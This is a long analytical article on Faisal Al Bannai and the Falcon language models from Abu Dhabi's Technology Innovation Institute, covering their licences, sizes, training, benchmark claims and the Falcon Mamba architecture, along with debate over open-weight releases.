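# Faisal Al Bannai on the later Falcon models, from Falcon 2 to Falcon-H1

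## Al Bannai's role and the Falcon models before 2024

Faisal Al Bannai is an Emirati businessman and government official who heads the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), the Abu Dhabi body that funds the Falcon language models. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or write computer code. Researchers at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), ATRC's applied research arm, build the Falcon models. Al Bannai decided to give the models away, and he speaks for them in public.

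The early Falcon models grew quickly, and the largest, which TII released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. TII then switched to smaller models. The next one, in May 2024, had 11 billion parameters, and the largest since then has 34 billion. By September 2024 Al Bannai was describing the aim as better performance with less, according to TIME's short profile *Faisal Al Bannai*. How freely TII chose that aim depends on what the early models could do and what it took to run them.

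### The council, the institute and the company

Abu Dhabi's ruler created ATRC by law in May 2020, and Al Bannai has been its secretary general from the start. The law put the council in charge of all research and development in the emirate, according to the state news agency WAM's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai Appointed as Secretary General* (2020). ATRC proposes policy, sets priorities and awards grants, and it may found or invest in companies. At the time, Al Bannai was also managing director and chief executive of EDGE, an Abu Dhabi defence and technology group that he now chairs. Before his public posts, he started Axiom Telecom, which became the Middle East's biggest mobile phone distributor, according to Business Today Middle East's *H.E. Faisal Al Bannai, Chairman, EDGE Group* (2026).

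In April 2024 he also became adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for strategic research and advanced technology affairs, a federal post with the rank of minister. He still held both offices in September 2026, when Al Bayan's *فيصل البناي* (2026) reported his remarks on technology ties with Germany.

The Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) works through three organisations, according to its profile, *Science and Technology into Sovereign Capability*. ASPIRE runs research challenges, TII does the research, and VentureOne turns results into businesses. VentureOne formed one of these businesses, AI71, to sell products and services based on Falcon, and Abu Dhabi's crown prince launched it on 28 November 2023. The plan was to keep the general models open and charge for versions built for particular fields. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi launches new global AI company*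 named the first three: LAW71 for lawyers, RAZI71 for medicine and ASK71 for education. Two days after the launch, TAMM, the emirate's online platform for government services, announced a pilot.

In The National's *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company* (2023), Al Bannai said that customers of an AI service hand over their most sensitive information to get an analysis back. With AI71, he wanted to "bring back control to the owner of the data". An organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its documents to anyone. Aletihad's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed launches Advanced Technology Research Council's new AI* (2023) reported that he also promised at the launch to keep Falcon open permanently.

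The World Governments Summit's page *H.E. Faisal Albannai*, from the programme for its February 2024 summit, lists him as chairman of AI71 as well as secretary general of ATRC. The official who paid for Falcon out of public money therefore also chaired the company that sold products built on it. That is a good reason to look for figures from other sources, though it doesn't make his claims about the models false.

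### Falcon 40B and Falcon 180B

On 25 May 2023 ATRC announced that anyone could use Falcon 40B for research or business. The "40B" stands for its 40 billion parameters, which are numbers set more or less at random before training. Training repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in its training text. Anyone who has the finished numbers, also called weights, and knows how they fit together has a working model. TII trained Falcon 40B on one trillion tokens, mostly from web pages.

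Parameter and token counts are easy to confuse. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2023) described Falcon 180B as "trained on 180 billion parameters" in its announcement of the TAMM pilot. A model learns from tokens and stores what it has learned in its parameters.

"We wanted to contribute to the community, to accelerate the use of AI," Al Bannai said in Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023). Asked about privacy, he said ATRC has no access to the data users enter when they deploy the model themselves, an early form of the argument he would use for AI71. ATRC said most developers at the time allowed only non-commercial use.

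Falcon 180B followed in September. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes all three first-generation models, the smallest of which has 7 billion parameters. TII trained the largest on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For Falcon 180B, that is about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 43,750 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a million billion operations a second for a day). The TII team reports 43,500 petaflop-days, compared with the 2,800 that Falcon 40B took.

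On the team's own average over a set of language tests, Falcon 7B scored 60.8, Falcon 40B 67.1 and Falcon 180B 70.3. Falcon 180B gained 3.2 points over Falcon 40B with fifteen times the computing, whereas Falcon 40B had gained 6.3 points over Falcon 7B with about four times the computing. Points near the top of a scale can be harder to gain, so the 3.2 points may be worth more than they look.

Falcon 40B and Falcon 180B both reached the top of the leaderboard for open models at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, but that ranking leaves out closed models such as GPT-4. Almazrouei and colleagues also called Falcon 180B, to their knowledge, one of the three best language models in the world, beside OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. This broader claim has less support and was a generous reading of their evidence. They found that the model came near PaLM-2-Large, and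 they could compare it with GPT-4 on only a limited set of tasks.

Al Bannai thought that if the model was as good as the team believed, the boost to the country's reputation would be all the return the government needed, TIME reported in April 2024. The magazine said training had cost several million dollars. Before Falcon, Al Bannai said, "we were not on the map", but "with 25 people, we did that". The team does seem to have been small, since the Falcon paper has fourteen authors. Philipp Schmid, a researcher at Hugging Face, told TIME that the UAE had not been well known for training models, but that more or less by the next day people knew it could.

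Al Bannai calls Falcon open source, but "open-weight" is the better description. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever else its makers withhold. In the stricter sense, software is open source when its licence puts no restrictions on use and its makers publish enough for others to study and rebuild it. TII released the 7B and 40B models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but gave Falcon 180B a "responsible use" licence with its own terms. It also withheld most of the data. Its researchers had collected about 5 trillion tokens of filtered web text and published an extract of 600 billion, or 12 percent. They described their methods at length, which few developers of large models were doing in 2023. An outside laboratory could therefore run Falcon 180B, adapt it and learn from how TII made it, but lacked most of the data needed to rebuild it.

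### Why size decides who can run a model

A computer running one of these models has to keep all the parameters in fast memory, because it uses them again for every token it produces. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, which is two bytes, so the memory needed in gigabytes (GB) is twice the number of parameters in billions. Storing each parameter in four bits cuts that to a quarter.

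| Model | Parameters | At two bytes each | At four bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 360 GB | 90 GB |
| Falcon 40B (2023) | 40 billion | 80 GB | 20 GB |
| Largest Falcon-H1 (2025) | 34 billion | 68 GB | 17 GB |
| Falcon 2 (2024) | 11 billion | 22 GB | 5.5 GB |
| Smallest Falcon 3 (2024) | 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB |

The A100, the data-centre graphics processor (GPU) on which TII trained Falcon, comes with 40 or 80 GB of memory. A model with 34 billion parameters fits on one 80 GB A100, but Falcon 180B needs five just to hold its weights, and Almazrouei and colleagues describe eight as the typical set-up. A laptop typically has between 8 and 32 GB, which the operating system and every open program share, but that is enough on almost any laptop for a model with 1 billion parameters.

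Besides its weights, a model of this kind has to store some numbers for every token it has read, and these add up in long texts. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives dimensions for Falcon 2 that work out at about a quarter of a megabyte per token, or 2 GB for the longest text it accepts, 8,192 tokens. With the 22 GB of weights, the total is 24 GB, which is the memory of the A10, a smaller data-centre card. The TII team designed the model to fit on one.

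Storing each parameter in four bits makes the 34-billion-parameter model small enough for a well-equipped laptop, but Falcon 180B still needs 90 GB, more than a single A100 can hold. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the method rounds every parameter coarsely, and the model usually loses some accuracy.

Published memory figures don't always follow this arithmetic. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) lists 320 GB for Falcon 180B, 40 GB for Falcon 40B and 15 GB for Falcon 7B. These figures work out to about 1.8, 1 and 2.1 bytes per parameter, so they must be based on different ways of storing the weights and are a poor guide to how the models compare. The review still correctly concludes that one of the main attractions of open models is being able to run them on one's own modest hardware, and that Falcon 180B was too big for that.

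This requirement complicates Al Bannai's argument about data. Owners of sensitive data keep full control of it when they run the model on their own machines, but few organisations own eight A100s. The rest would have to rent them from a cloud company, which may well be better than sending documents to the model's developer but still involves an outside supplier. Falcon 7B was small enough to run on an Apple laptop chip, but it scored almost ten points lower. In Capacity's 2025 interview *Inside Falcon*, Hakim Hacid, a chief researcher at TII, gave the hardware problem as a reason for building smaller models: "Not everyone has access to high-end GPUs to run models."

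### The Falcon Foundation and the spring of 2024

On 13 February 2024, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, the Technology Innovation Institute (2024) announced the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit to support open-source generative AI, beginning with Falcon. TII pledged $300 million as a founding member. If training Falcon had cost several million dollars, as TIME reported, the pledge would pay for dozens of such runs. The foundation was to provide computing for further work on Falcon, help industries adapt the models to their needs, and give contributors a share in its decisions. However, TII named no other founding member and gave no timetable for spending the money.

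The announcement gives several reasons for this. Sharing knowledge would speed up development and put AI within more people's reach, and the work would help Abu Dhabi and the UAE "leapfrog into a technology-driven future". It also cites a more practical benefit, that an organisation less dependent on outside vendors could make its own technical choices and stay in business if a supplier failed it. Open weights do offer that protection, since a supplier cannot switch off a copy someone has already downloaded. The point about vendors comes from TII's press text, while Al Bannai's own statement that day was about steering AI "towards greater transparency and accessibility".

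Meanwhile the case for very large open models was getting weaker, for a reason the Falcon team had partly foreseen. In 2022 researchers at Google's DeepMind had worked out how best to divide a fixed training budget between a bigger model and more data, arriving at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Falcon 180B, at 19, follows this ratio closely, and Almazrouei and colleagues present it as the first publicly documented model of its scale to do so. But the ratio makes the best use of the training budget without accounting for the cost of running the model. A developer trains a model once, while a larger model costs more to run every time someone uses it, so it can make sense to train a small model on far more text than the ratio suggests. Almazrouei and colleagues made this point themselves, and their own Falcon 7B had more than 200 tokens per parameter.

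Other developers pushed the idea further. Malartic and colleagues list the French company Mistral's Mistral-7B, Google's Gemma-7B and Meta's Llama3-8B, released in April 2024, among the small models that performed well for their size. TII's researchers rated Gemma-7B about level with their new 11-billion-parameter model on the Hugging Face leaderboard's tasks, and rated that model above Falcon 40B. These ratings are averages over a handful of tests, and they don't show that any 7-billion-parameter model had caught up with Falcon 180B. But less than a year after Al Bannai opened Falcon 40B to the public, a developer could get similar results from Gemma-7B with under 20 GB of weights, compared with 80 GB for Falcon 40B.

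## Falcon 2 and Falcon Mamba, May to August 2024

TII released Falcon 2 on 13 May 2024, eight months after Falcon 180B, in two versions. Falcon 2 11B handles only text, while Falcon 2 11B VLM (vision-language model) also accepts images and answers questions about them. The text model is about a sixteenth the size of Falcon 180B.

Al Bannai said little about model size in his statement for TII's launch page, *Meet Falcon 2*. He reaffirmed TII's commitment to open source and to the Falcon Foundation, and said he wanted "developers and entities that value their privacy" to have one of the best models. Hakim Hacid made the argument for small models, saying that they need less computing power, help meet sustainability criteria and can run on devices close to the user instead of in a data centre.

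Al Bannai talked more about competition when he spoke to journalists. "We're very proud that we can still punch way above our weight," he said in Reuters' *UAE releases new AI model to compete with big tech* (2024), adding that work on Falcon 3 had begun. In an interview carried in Gulf News' *UAE-based TII releases new Falcon AI model to challenge Meta, OpenAI*, he said TII had achieved "way higher performance than a lot of the bigger guys" with a fraction of their computing and staff. He said the vision model could analyse chest X-rays, educational material and construction documents, and that AI71 was already trying out Falcon in hospitals, law firms and call centres.

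### The promise to stay open

Al Bannai also told Gulf News that Falcon's development would move to the Falcon Foundation, whose charter would ensure that Falcon "will stay forever open-source". He based the idea on the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports the open-source operating system Linux. A charter would matter mostly for future models, since downloaded copies stay usable. It could set out who may change the open-source policy and how.

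TII does not appear to have published the charter. It has kept releasing weights, and the European Open Source AI Index lists a download link for the largest Falcon-H1 model, from 2025. But without a public charter, outsiders can judge TII only by its practice, which later leaders could change.

TII released Falcon 2 under the TII Falcon License 2.0, which is based on Apache 2.0 but adds an acceptable use policy. TII announced this policy on the same page where it advertised "unrestricted access". In the strict sense of open source, Falcon 2 was less open than Falcon 40B, which had no such policy.

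### How TII trained Falcon 2

Falcon 2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To get a strong model that is cheap to run, TII trained it on 5.5 trillion tokens. That is 500 tokens per parameter, up from 19 for Falcon 180B.

Malartic and colleagues trained the model in four stages. The first used 4.5 trillion tokens in passages of up to 2,048 tokens, the second used 250 billion in passages of up to 4,096, and the third used 250 billion in passages of up to 8,192. Starting with short passages reduces computation because the work of comparing tokens grows with the square of the passage length. For the last 500 billion tokens, the team switched to a "high-quality proprietary mixture" of general, technical, code, maths and reasoning data.

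That last stage largely determined how Falcon 2 compared with its rivals. Hugging Face's leaderboard averaged six tests. *Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on TII's next model, gives the leaderboard scores for Falcon 2, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B. The table also includes Malartic and colleagues' scores for Falcon 2 before its final stage.

| Test | Falcon 2 before stage four | Falcon 2 as released | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
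|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 60.2 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 61.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely ending) | 83.7 | 82.9 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 59.6 | 58.4 | 66.7 | 64.6 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 78.8 | 78.3 | 78.5 | 79.0 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 41.3 | 52.6 | 42.9 | 44.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 22.0 | 53.8 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
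| Average | 57.6 | 64.28 | 62.62 | 63.75 |

Falcon 2's fourth training stage used 9 percent of the training tokens and raised the model's average benchmark score by almost seven points. The whole gain came from maths and TruthfulQA, while the other four scores fell slightly. Before this stage, Falcon 2's average was five points below Llama 3 8B's.

Some of this was real progress. The model also solved 29.6 percent of short Python programming tasks, up from 17.9 percent, and those tasks aren't part of the leaderboard. However, the new data in the final stage was mainly English, and that stage made the model worse at writing summaries in other languages. Its combined score for German summaries fell from 0.127 to 0.075. TII advertised Falcon 2 as multilingual, and it still did well on multiple-choice questions in those languages.

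### What the rankings verify

At the launch, TII reported an average of 64.28 for Falcon 2 and 64.29 for Gemma 7B. The Abu Dhabi Media Office described the result as "independently verified by Hugging Face", which is fair in that Hugging Face ran the tests itself. But the 0.01 gap between the models is not meaningful, since Zuo and colleagues later reported 63.75 for Gemma on the same leaderboard, about half a point below TII's figure.

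Test scores can't show whether a model saw the questions, or close copies of them, in training, and outsiders can't check because TII has not published the stage-four data mixture. An equal-weight average of six tests also doesn't establish which model is better overall. A developer who cared about broad factual knowledge would choose Llama based on MMLU.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests in a single index that also covers large and closed models. Its *Falcon 2 11B* ranks the model 33rd of the 61 it tracked at the time of release. The page compares Falcon 2 with a Meta model of 18 April 2024, whose test scores match those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, not the 70-billion one. The Meta model scores 116 and Falcon 2 scores 110, whereas Hugging Face's leaderboard ranks Falcon 2 higher. Falcon 2 compares better with TII's Falcon 180B, which is about 16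 times as large but scores only two points more, at 112.

Al Bannai's claim about computing holds up against Llama 3 8B, though the saving is modest. At six operations per parameter per token, Falcon 2 took about 3.6 × 10²³ operations. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so its 8-billion-parameter model took about 7.2 × 10²³, twice as many. The claim about staff is easy to believe, since the Falcon 2 report has 17 authors and Gulf News put the whole team at about 60 researchers working on several AI services. The claim of "way higher performance" is harder to defend, because Falcon 2 beat Llama 3 8B by 1.7 points on one average and lost to it on Epoch's index. Meta had also released the much stronger 70-billion-parameter version on the same day as the small one.

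### How the vision model works

Falcon 2 11B VLM connects the language model to an existing image encoder, OpenAI's CLIP. The encoder cuts a picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers describing its contents. A small two-layer network, the projector, converts each list into the form the language model uses for a word. The language model then takes the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence and produces an answer one token at a time.

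The TII team first trained only the projector, on 558,000 captioned images, leaving the encoder and language model unchanged. It then trained the projector and language model together on 1.2 million examples of instructions and conversations about images. The team also adopted a method from LLaVA-NeXT, a family of open vision models, for encoding images at high resolution to help the model make out small objects.

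That debt undercuts TII's boast that its model was "the only one currently in the top tier market" able to turn images into text. Malartic and colleagues compare it with three LLaVA-NeXT models of similar size. Anyone could already download those models, which also turn images into text. On the thirteen tests with scores for all four models, Falcon averages 69.3 and the best LLaVA-NeXT model 67.7, a small but respectable lead.

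The tests give some support to the uses Al Bannai named. Falcon scores 76.9 on questions about scanned documents, close to the best LLaVA-NeXT model's 77.4. None of the tests is medical, so they offer no evidence that Falcon can read a chest X-ray.

### Falcon Mamba and the memory problem

In May, Al Bannai said to expect another version of Falcon within two months. TII's next release, Falcon Mamba 7B, came three months later, on 12 August. It is a state space model rather than a transformer, and it compresses all the text it has processed into a memory of fixed size.

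A transformer instead keeps a record that grows with the text. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and stores them so that they don't have to be computed again. To produce the next token, the layer compares the current position with all the earlier keys and blends the values whose keys match best. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 sets ("heads") of keys and values, and each key or value has 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). A text of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel, takes 16 GiB of memory on top of the weights.

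Mamba, the design that Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced, replaces this record with a running summary called the state. Two equations describe what a layer does when it reads token number *t*:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the input from the current token, hₜ₋₁ is the old state, hₜ is the new one and yₜ is the output. Each layer of Falcon Mamba does this in 8,192 parallel channels, and the state of each channel is a list of 16 numbers. In every channel, the layer goes through four steps:

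1. It computes Bₜ, Cₜ and a step size, Δₜ, from the current token.
2. It multiplies each of the 16 old numbers by a factor between 0 and 1. These factors make up Aₜ, and they shrink as Δₜ grows.
3. It adds the new input, scaled by Bₜ, which grows with Δₜ.
4. It uses Cₜ to combine the 16 updated numbers into one output.

The step size, Δₜ, controls how much of the old state the model keeps and how much of the new token it adds. Each factor in Aₜ equals e raised to the power Δₜ × A, where A is a negative number fixed by training. If A is −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90 percent of the old number and adds a little of the new token, whereas a step size of 3 keeps only 5 percent, and the new token largely replaces the rest. Earlier state space models used the same settings for every token. Gu and Dao's main change was to compute them from the token itself, so that a model could learn to store a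 name and ignore filler.

After each step, the computer needs only the new state and a small buffer for the last few tokens, neither of which grows as the text gets longer. Falcon Mamba has 64 layers, so its state contains 64 × 8,192 × 16 numbers, about 8.4 million, which take 16 MiB at two bytes each.

| Tokens read so far | Transformer's keys and values | Falcon Mamba's state |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 MiB | 16 MiB |
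| 8,192 | 1 GiB | 16 MiB |
| 131,072 | 16 GiB | 16 MiB |

### Falcon Mamba's results

Zuo and colleagues trained Falcon Mamba on 5.8 trillion tokens, mostly Falcon 2's data without the other languages. TII measured its average on the six leaderboard tests at 64.09, just below Falcon 2's and above Llama 3.1 8B's 62.28. Hugging Face itself ran the six harder tests of its new leaderboard, where Falcon Mamba averages 15.04, compared with 13.78 for both Falcon 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and 15.28 for Gemma 7B.

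The lead over Llama comes from one test, which measures whether a model follows formatting instructions such as a word limit. Falcon Mamba scores 33.4 on it and Llama 3.1 8B scores 12.7. TII had mixed some instruction-following examples into the last part of training, which may explain much of the gap. On the other five tests, Llama averages 14.0 and Falcon Mamba 11.4.

TII's press release *UAE’s Technology Innovation Institute Revolutionizes AI Language Models With New Architecture* (2024) called Falcon Mamba the world's best open state space model, again "independently verified by Hugging Face". It had very few rivals. Zuo and colleagues' tables include only one pure state space model from another developer and omit an 8-billion-parameter one that Nvidia's researchers had released that year. Falcon Mamba would probably have beaten that too, since it scores 62.1 on MMLU and Nvidia's model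 scores 48.7.

The speed test supports the main claim about the design. On a single Nvidia H100, TII had Falcon Mamba and Mistral 7B each generate up to 130,000 tokens from a one-token prompt. Falcon Mamba's speed stayed constant and its peak memory use did not rise, while Mistral slowed down and used steadily more memory. TII said it chose Mistral because the model's attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens, which saves memory. But Mistral's memory use would have levelled off if the software had discarded the data for tokens outside that window. The software seems to have kept the data for all earlier tokens, which gave Falcon Mamba an advantage in the comparison.

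Reading a long text also differs from writing one. Most software processes a prompt all at once, which makes Falcon Mamba's memory use grow with the prompt's length too. Processing the prompt in small pieces avoids this, but Zuo and colleagues wrote that existing software needed more work to do it well.

### What a fixed memory loses

In the press release, TII recommended state space models for understanding "a whole book". But its researchers had trained Falcon Mamba on passages of at most 8,192 tokens, and they wrote that handling long texts had not been a priority.

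A transformer can look up an exact detail because it keeps the keys and values for every token, while a state space model can retrieve that detail only if it saved it in its state when processing the text. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a fixed-size state limits how long a text a model can copy, because a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a limited number of texts. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy far longer texts.

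Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, measured the effect in models of about 8 billion parameters trained on the same data. They gave each model a phone book and asked for one person's number. The transformer was almost always right up to 4,096 tokens, the longest text it had trained on. The pure Mamba models began to make mistakes after about 500 tokens, though their wrong answers often had several correct digits.

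Zuo and colleagues replied that good data and training can make up for much of this, and pointed to Falcon Mamba's results on tests such as MMLU. Work by Waleffe and colleagues suggests they were right about such tests. Their Mamba-2 model, a later version of the design, trailed the transformer by 17 points on MMLU after training on 1.1 trillion tokens and by only 1.4 after 3.5 trillion, but it still had trouble with the phone book task.

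Falcon Mamba has the same weakness. In *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) gave its instruction-tuned version 1,200-token texts containing between 15 and 160 paired items and asked for the partner of one item. The model was right slightly more than 80 percent of the time when there were few pairs, but it could recall only a handful when there were many. Splitting the text into chunks and answering from the most promising one kept accuracy steady however many pairs there were. The same method improved the model's score by 28 percent on LongBench, a set of more realistic long-text tasks.

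State size alone can't explain a failure at 1,200 tokens. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 entries, so 16 bits are enough to identify a token, and a 16 MiB state could in principle store eight million tokens. No model uses its state that efficiently, but 1,200 tokens is far below that limit. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, found a further cause in two other Mamba models. They named the person before showing the phone book, so the model had to save only one number, and it still often failed. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. Raising the step size at the digits of the wanted number, about ten tokens, made its accuracy almost perfect.

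The state therefore had room for the number, but the model did not store it reliably. Yarden and colleagues traced this to timing. A token passes through the layers in order, and the model needed nearly ten layers to identify the relevant entry. The step sizes took several more layers to reflect this, and by then the token had already passed some of the layers that matter most for storing it. TII later added attention back alongside Mamba in Falcon-H1.

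### Al Bannai on Falcon Mamba

In the August press release, Al Bannai called Falcon Mamba "TII's fourth consecutive top-ranked AI model" and said it reinforced Abu Dhabi's place as a global hub for AI research and development. He did not mention memory, speed or running costs, which were the reasons for the model's design. TII discussed those elsewhere in the release.

His count of four also depends on increasingly narrow categories. Falcon 40B and Falcon 180B led Hugging Face's ranking of open models. Falcon 2 tied for first among small ones, by TII's account, and Falcon Mamba came first among state space models.

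He did discuss efficiency soon afterwards, in the profile that TIME published on 5 September. The magazine presented Falcon 2 and Falcon Mamba as results of his pursuit of efficiency and his interest in models that handle images. But he also told the magazine that he was working on a larger model that could handle more than text, to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

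## The case for open models and Falcon 3, November 2024 to February 2025

On 26 November 2024 TII opened its first Open-Source AI Summit in Abu Dhabi, with more than 300 people attending and speakers from Meta and Google DeepMind. Al Bannai had already defended open models on grounds of privacy and national reputation. Here he turned them into an argument about control. TII's press release, carried in The BrandBerries' *Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute Inaugurates Open-Source AI Summit* (2024), is the fullest record of what he said. His argument runs as follows:

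1. The company that owns a closed model controls the model and the data users give it, and innovation "begins and ends" with that company.
2. An open model grows within a community, and anyone, anywhere, can use it and build on it.
3. AI will be part of the fabric of society.
4. Therefore countries, companies and individuals need to decide who controls it.

Strictly, Al Bannai concluded only that people have to choose between open and closed models. He clearly wanted them to choose open ones, since he later called the opening of Falcon TII's "contribution to the world". An argument for that choice also requires the premise that control is worth more to users than whatever closed models do better. In late 2024 the best closed models were well ahead of anything TII had released. A hospital summarising patient records might accept a weaker model to keep the records in the building, while a software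 company with no sensitive data might not.

### Who controls the data

Al Bannai's claim about data, which he had already made for AI71, is the strongest part of the argument, because people who run Falcon on their own machines keep their documents private.

But whether the data is protected depends on where the model runs. The owner of a closed model can install it on a customer's own machines, and people who use an open model on someone else's servers give up their data much as they would with a closed one. Under terms that took effect in November 2025, for example, TII may use what people type into its Falcon mobile app to improve its models, subject to their privacy settings. TII also owns the rights to the app's answers, though users may use them.

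Al Bannai does not object to closed models as such. In September 2024 he told TIME that one of the UAE's advantages was its willingness to train future proprietary models for government and business clients on private data, such as records from hospitals and state-backed industries. "The real jewel is in the private data," he said. This fits the plan behind AI71 to offer general models free and charge for specialised ones. But open Falcon weights do not settle who controls the patient records used to train a proprietary model.

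The maker of an open model also keeps some influence over its answers. In the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's interview *Generative AI*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that Falcon 40B gave answers favourable to the government, sometimes at the expense of the truth. Anyone with the weights who notices the slant can retrain the model to correct it, which they couldn't do with a closed model.

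### Building on Falcon

Hakim Hacid went further than Al Bannai, telling Combs in *In Abu Dhabi, proponents of open-source AI development make their case* that users of an open model have "access to the whole system". Falcon's users do not have that full access. NVIDIA's *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct*, a page on a model TII released the following month, lists the training data as not publicly available. In *Falcon*, an entry on the later Falcon-H1, the European Open Source AI Index found no training code and only a small sample of data.

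The gap is clear even in TII's licence, which defines the "source" form of a work as the form best suited to modifying it and gives training datasets as an example. Under the licence, TII supplies the models in "object form only", a category that includes trained models. In ordinary software, the source form is the code a programmer writes, and the object form is the finished program a customer installs.

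With only the weights, outsiders can train Falcon further on their own documents, shrink it, or build a product around it, but they cannot remove a bad source from the training data and retrain the model. So Al Bannai's "we innovate together" is about half right, because people can build on each Falcon model once TII has finished it but have little part in making the next one.

In September 2026 another Abu Dhabi institute, IFM, went much further by releasing six models called K2 Horizon, the largest with 375 billion parameters, along with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). IFM's founder, Eric Xing, said the aim was to show what "a truly open model release can look like", according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). The release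 makes it harder to argue that a laboratory in Abu Dhabi has to withhold its data to build competitive models, though it came almost two years after the summit and so doesn't prove that TII could have done the same in 2024.

### Access for anyone, on conditions

The version of the TII Falcon License that TII (2024) issued in December gives everyone a perpetual, worldwide, irrevocable and royalty-free right to copy, change and distribute the models. Earlier versions were stricter. A licence that TII (2023) wrote for the first Falcon models, and soon replaced, required commercial users to pay royalties, and Falcon 180B's licence required companies to get separate permission to offer the model as a hosted service.

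The conditions concern use. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) forbids people to use the models:

- in any way that breaks any applicable law
- to exploit or harm "minors and/or living beings in any way"
- to generate or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others
- to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

Most developers would never break these rules on purpose, but some are worded very broadly. Read literally, the second covers advice on rat poison, and the fourth might cover a harsh but accurate restaurant review.

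Developers who pass on Falcon or a model derived from it must bind their own users to the same restrictions. They must also credit TII's technology in any public statement about a derived model. More importantly, TII can change the policy at any time, and users are supposed to keep checking the web page for the latest version. So although TII can't revoke the licence of a company that follows the rules, it can add a rule against what the company does. TII would have trouble enforcing such a rule against someone running the model privately, but a business with lawyers and a public product would have to take it more seriously.

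For these reasons Falcon is not open source in the strict sense, and the European Open Source AI Index calls TII's terms "not an open license". Al Bannai's claim that anyone can access Falcon is accurate in that anyone can download it. But when he talks about deciding who controls AI, he doesn't mention that TII kept some control for itself.

### The misuse objection

TII can't recall weights that someone has downloaded, which is the main objection to releasing them. The owner of a closed model can block an abusive customer or fix a dangerous flaw for all users at once. TII can do neither after releasing the weights, and a user with modest skills can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The acceptable use policy gives TII grounds to object only after the misuse, and only if it finds out who was responsible.

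A month before the summit, Tech Brew's *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?* (2024) gave fake intimate images and election interference as examples of the danger. Centre for Future Generations' more recent *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* cites a graver warning from the International AI Safety Report that future open-weight models would probably help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks or biological experiments.

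Philip Torr, a professor at Oxford, answered the objection at the summit. He discussed possible drawbacks and regulation, and argued that the benefits of open-source AI outweigh the risks in the long term, but TII's press release doesn't give his reasons. Even if he is right about open models in general, a developer has to decide about each model separately and can't reverse a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding case by case, with more openness for models whose makers have demonstrated their safety and restrictions where there is a credible threat of misuse.

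The Falcon models of 2024 would probably have passed such a test. Models of similar ability were already free to download, so releasing Falcon gave criminals little they didn't already have. That defence gets weaker as a developer approaches the frontier, and Al Bannai had said in September that he was working on a rival to GPT-4o.

He does not mention misuse or safety in any of the following statements:

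- the TIME profile of September 2024
- the summit speech of November 2024
- his launch statements for Falcon 3 in December 2024 and for its image, video and audio versions in January 2025
- the part of his February 2025 keynote that the organisers published.

These statements are short and mostly press quotations, so they are limited evidence of what he thinks in private. Others at TII did raise the subject. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, spoke of innovation with "equity and safety at its core" when the summit closed.

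### How TII made Falcon 3

TII released Falcon 3 on 17 December 2024, three weeks after the summit, in sizes of 1, 3, 7 and 10 billion parameters. Each size came in a base version for general text generation and an "instruct" version trained for conversation. TII's press release, *Falcon 3* (2024), gives a figure of 14 trillion training tokens for the whole family, but TII did only one full training run, for the 7B model, and made the others from existing models, as Hugging Face's *Falcon3* explains.

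The 7B model was trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, four times as many as Falcon 2. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, less than a sixth of what Falcon 180B needed.

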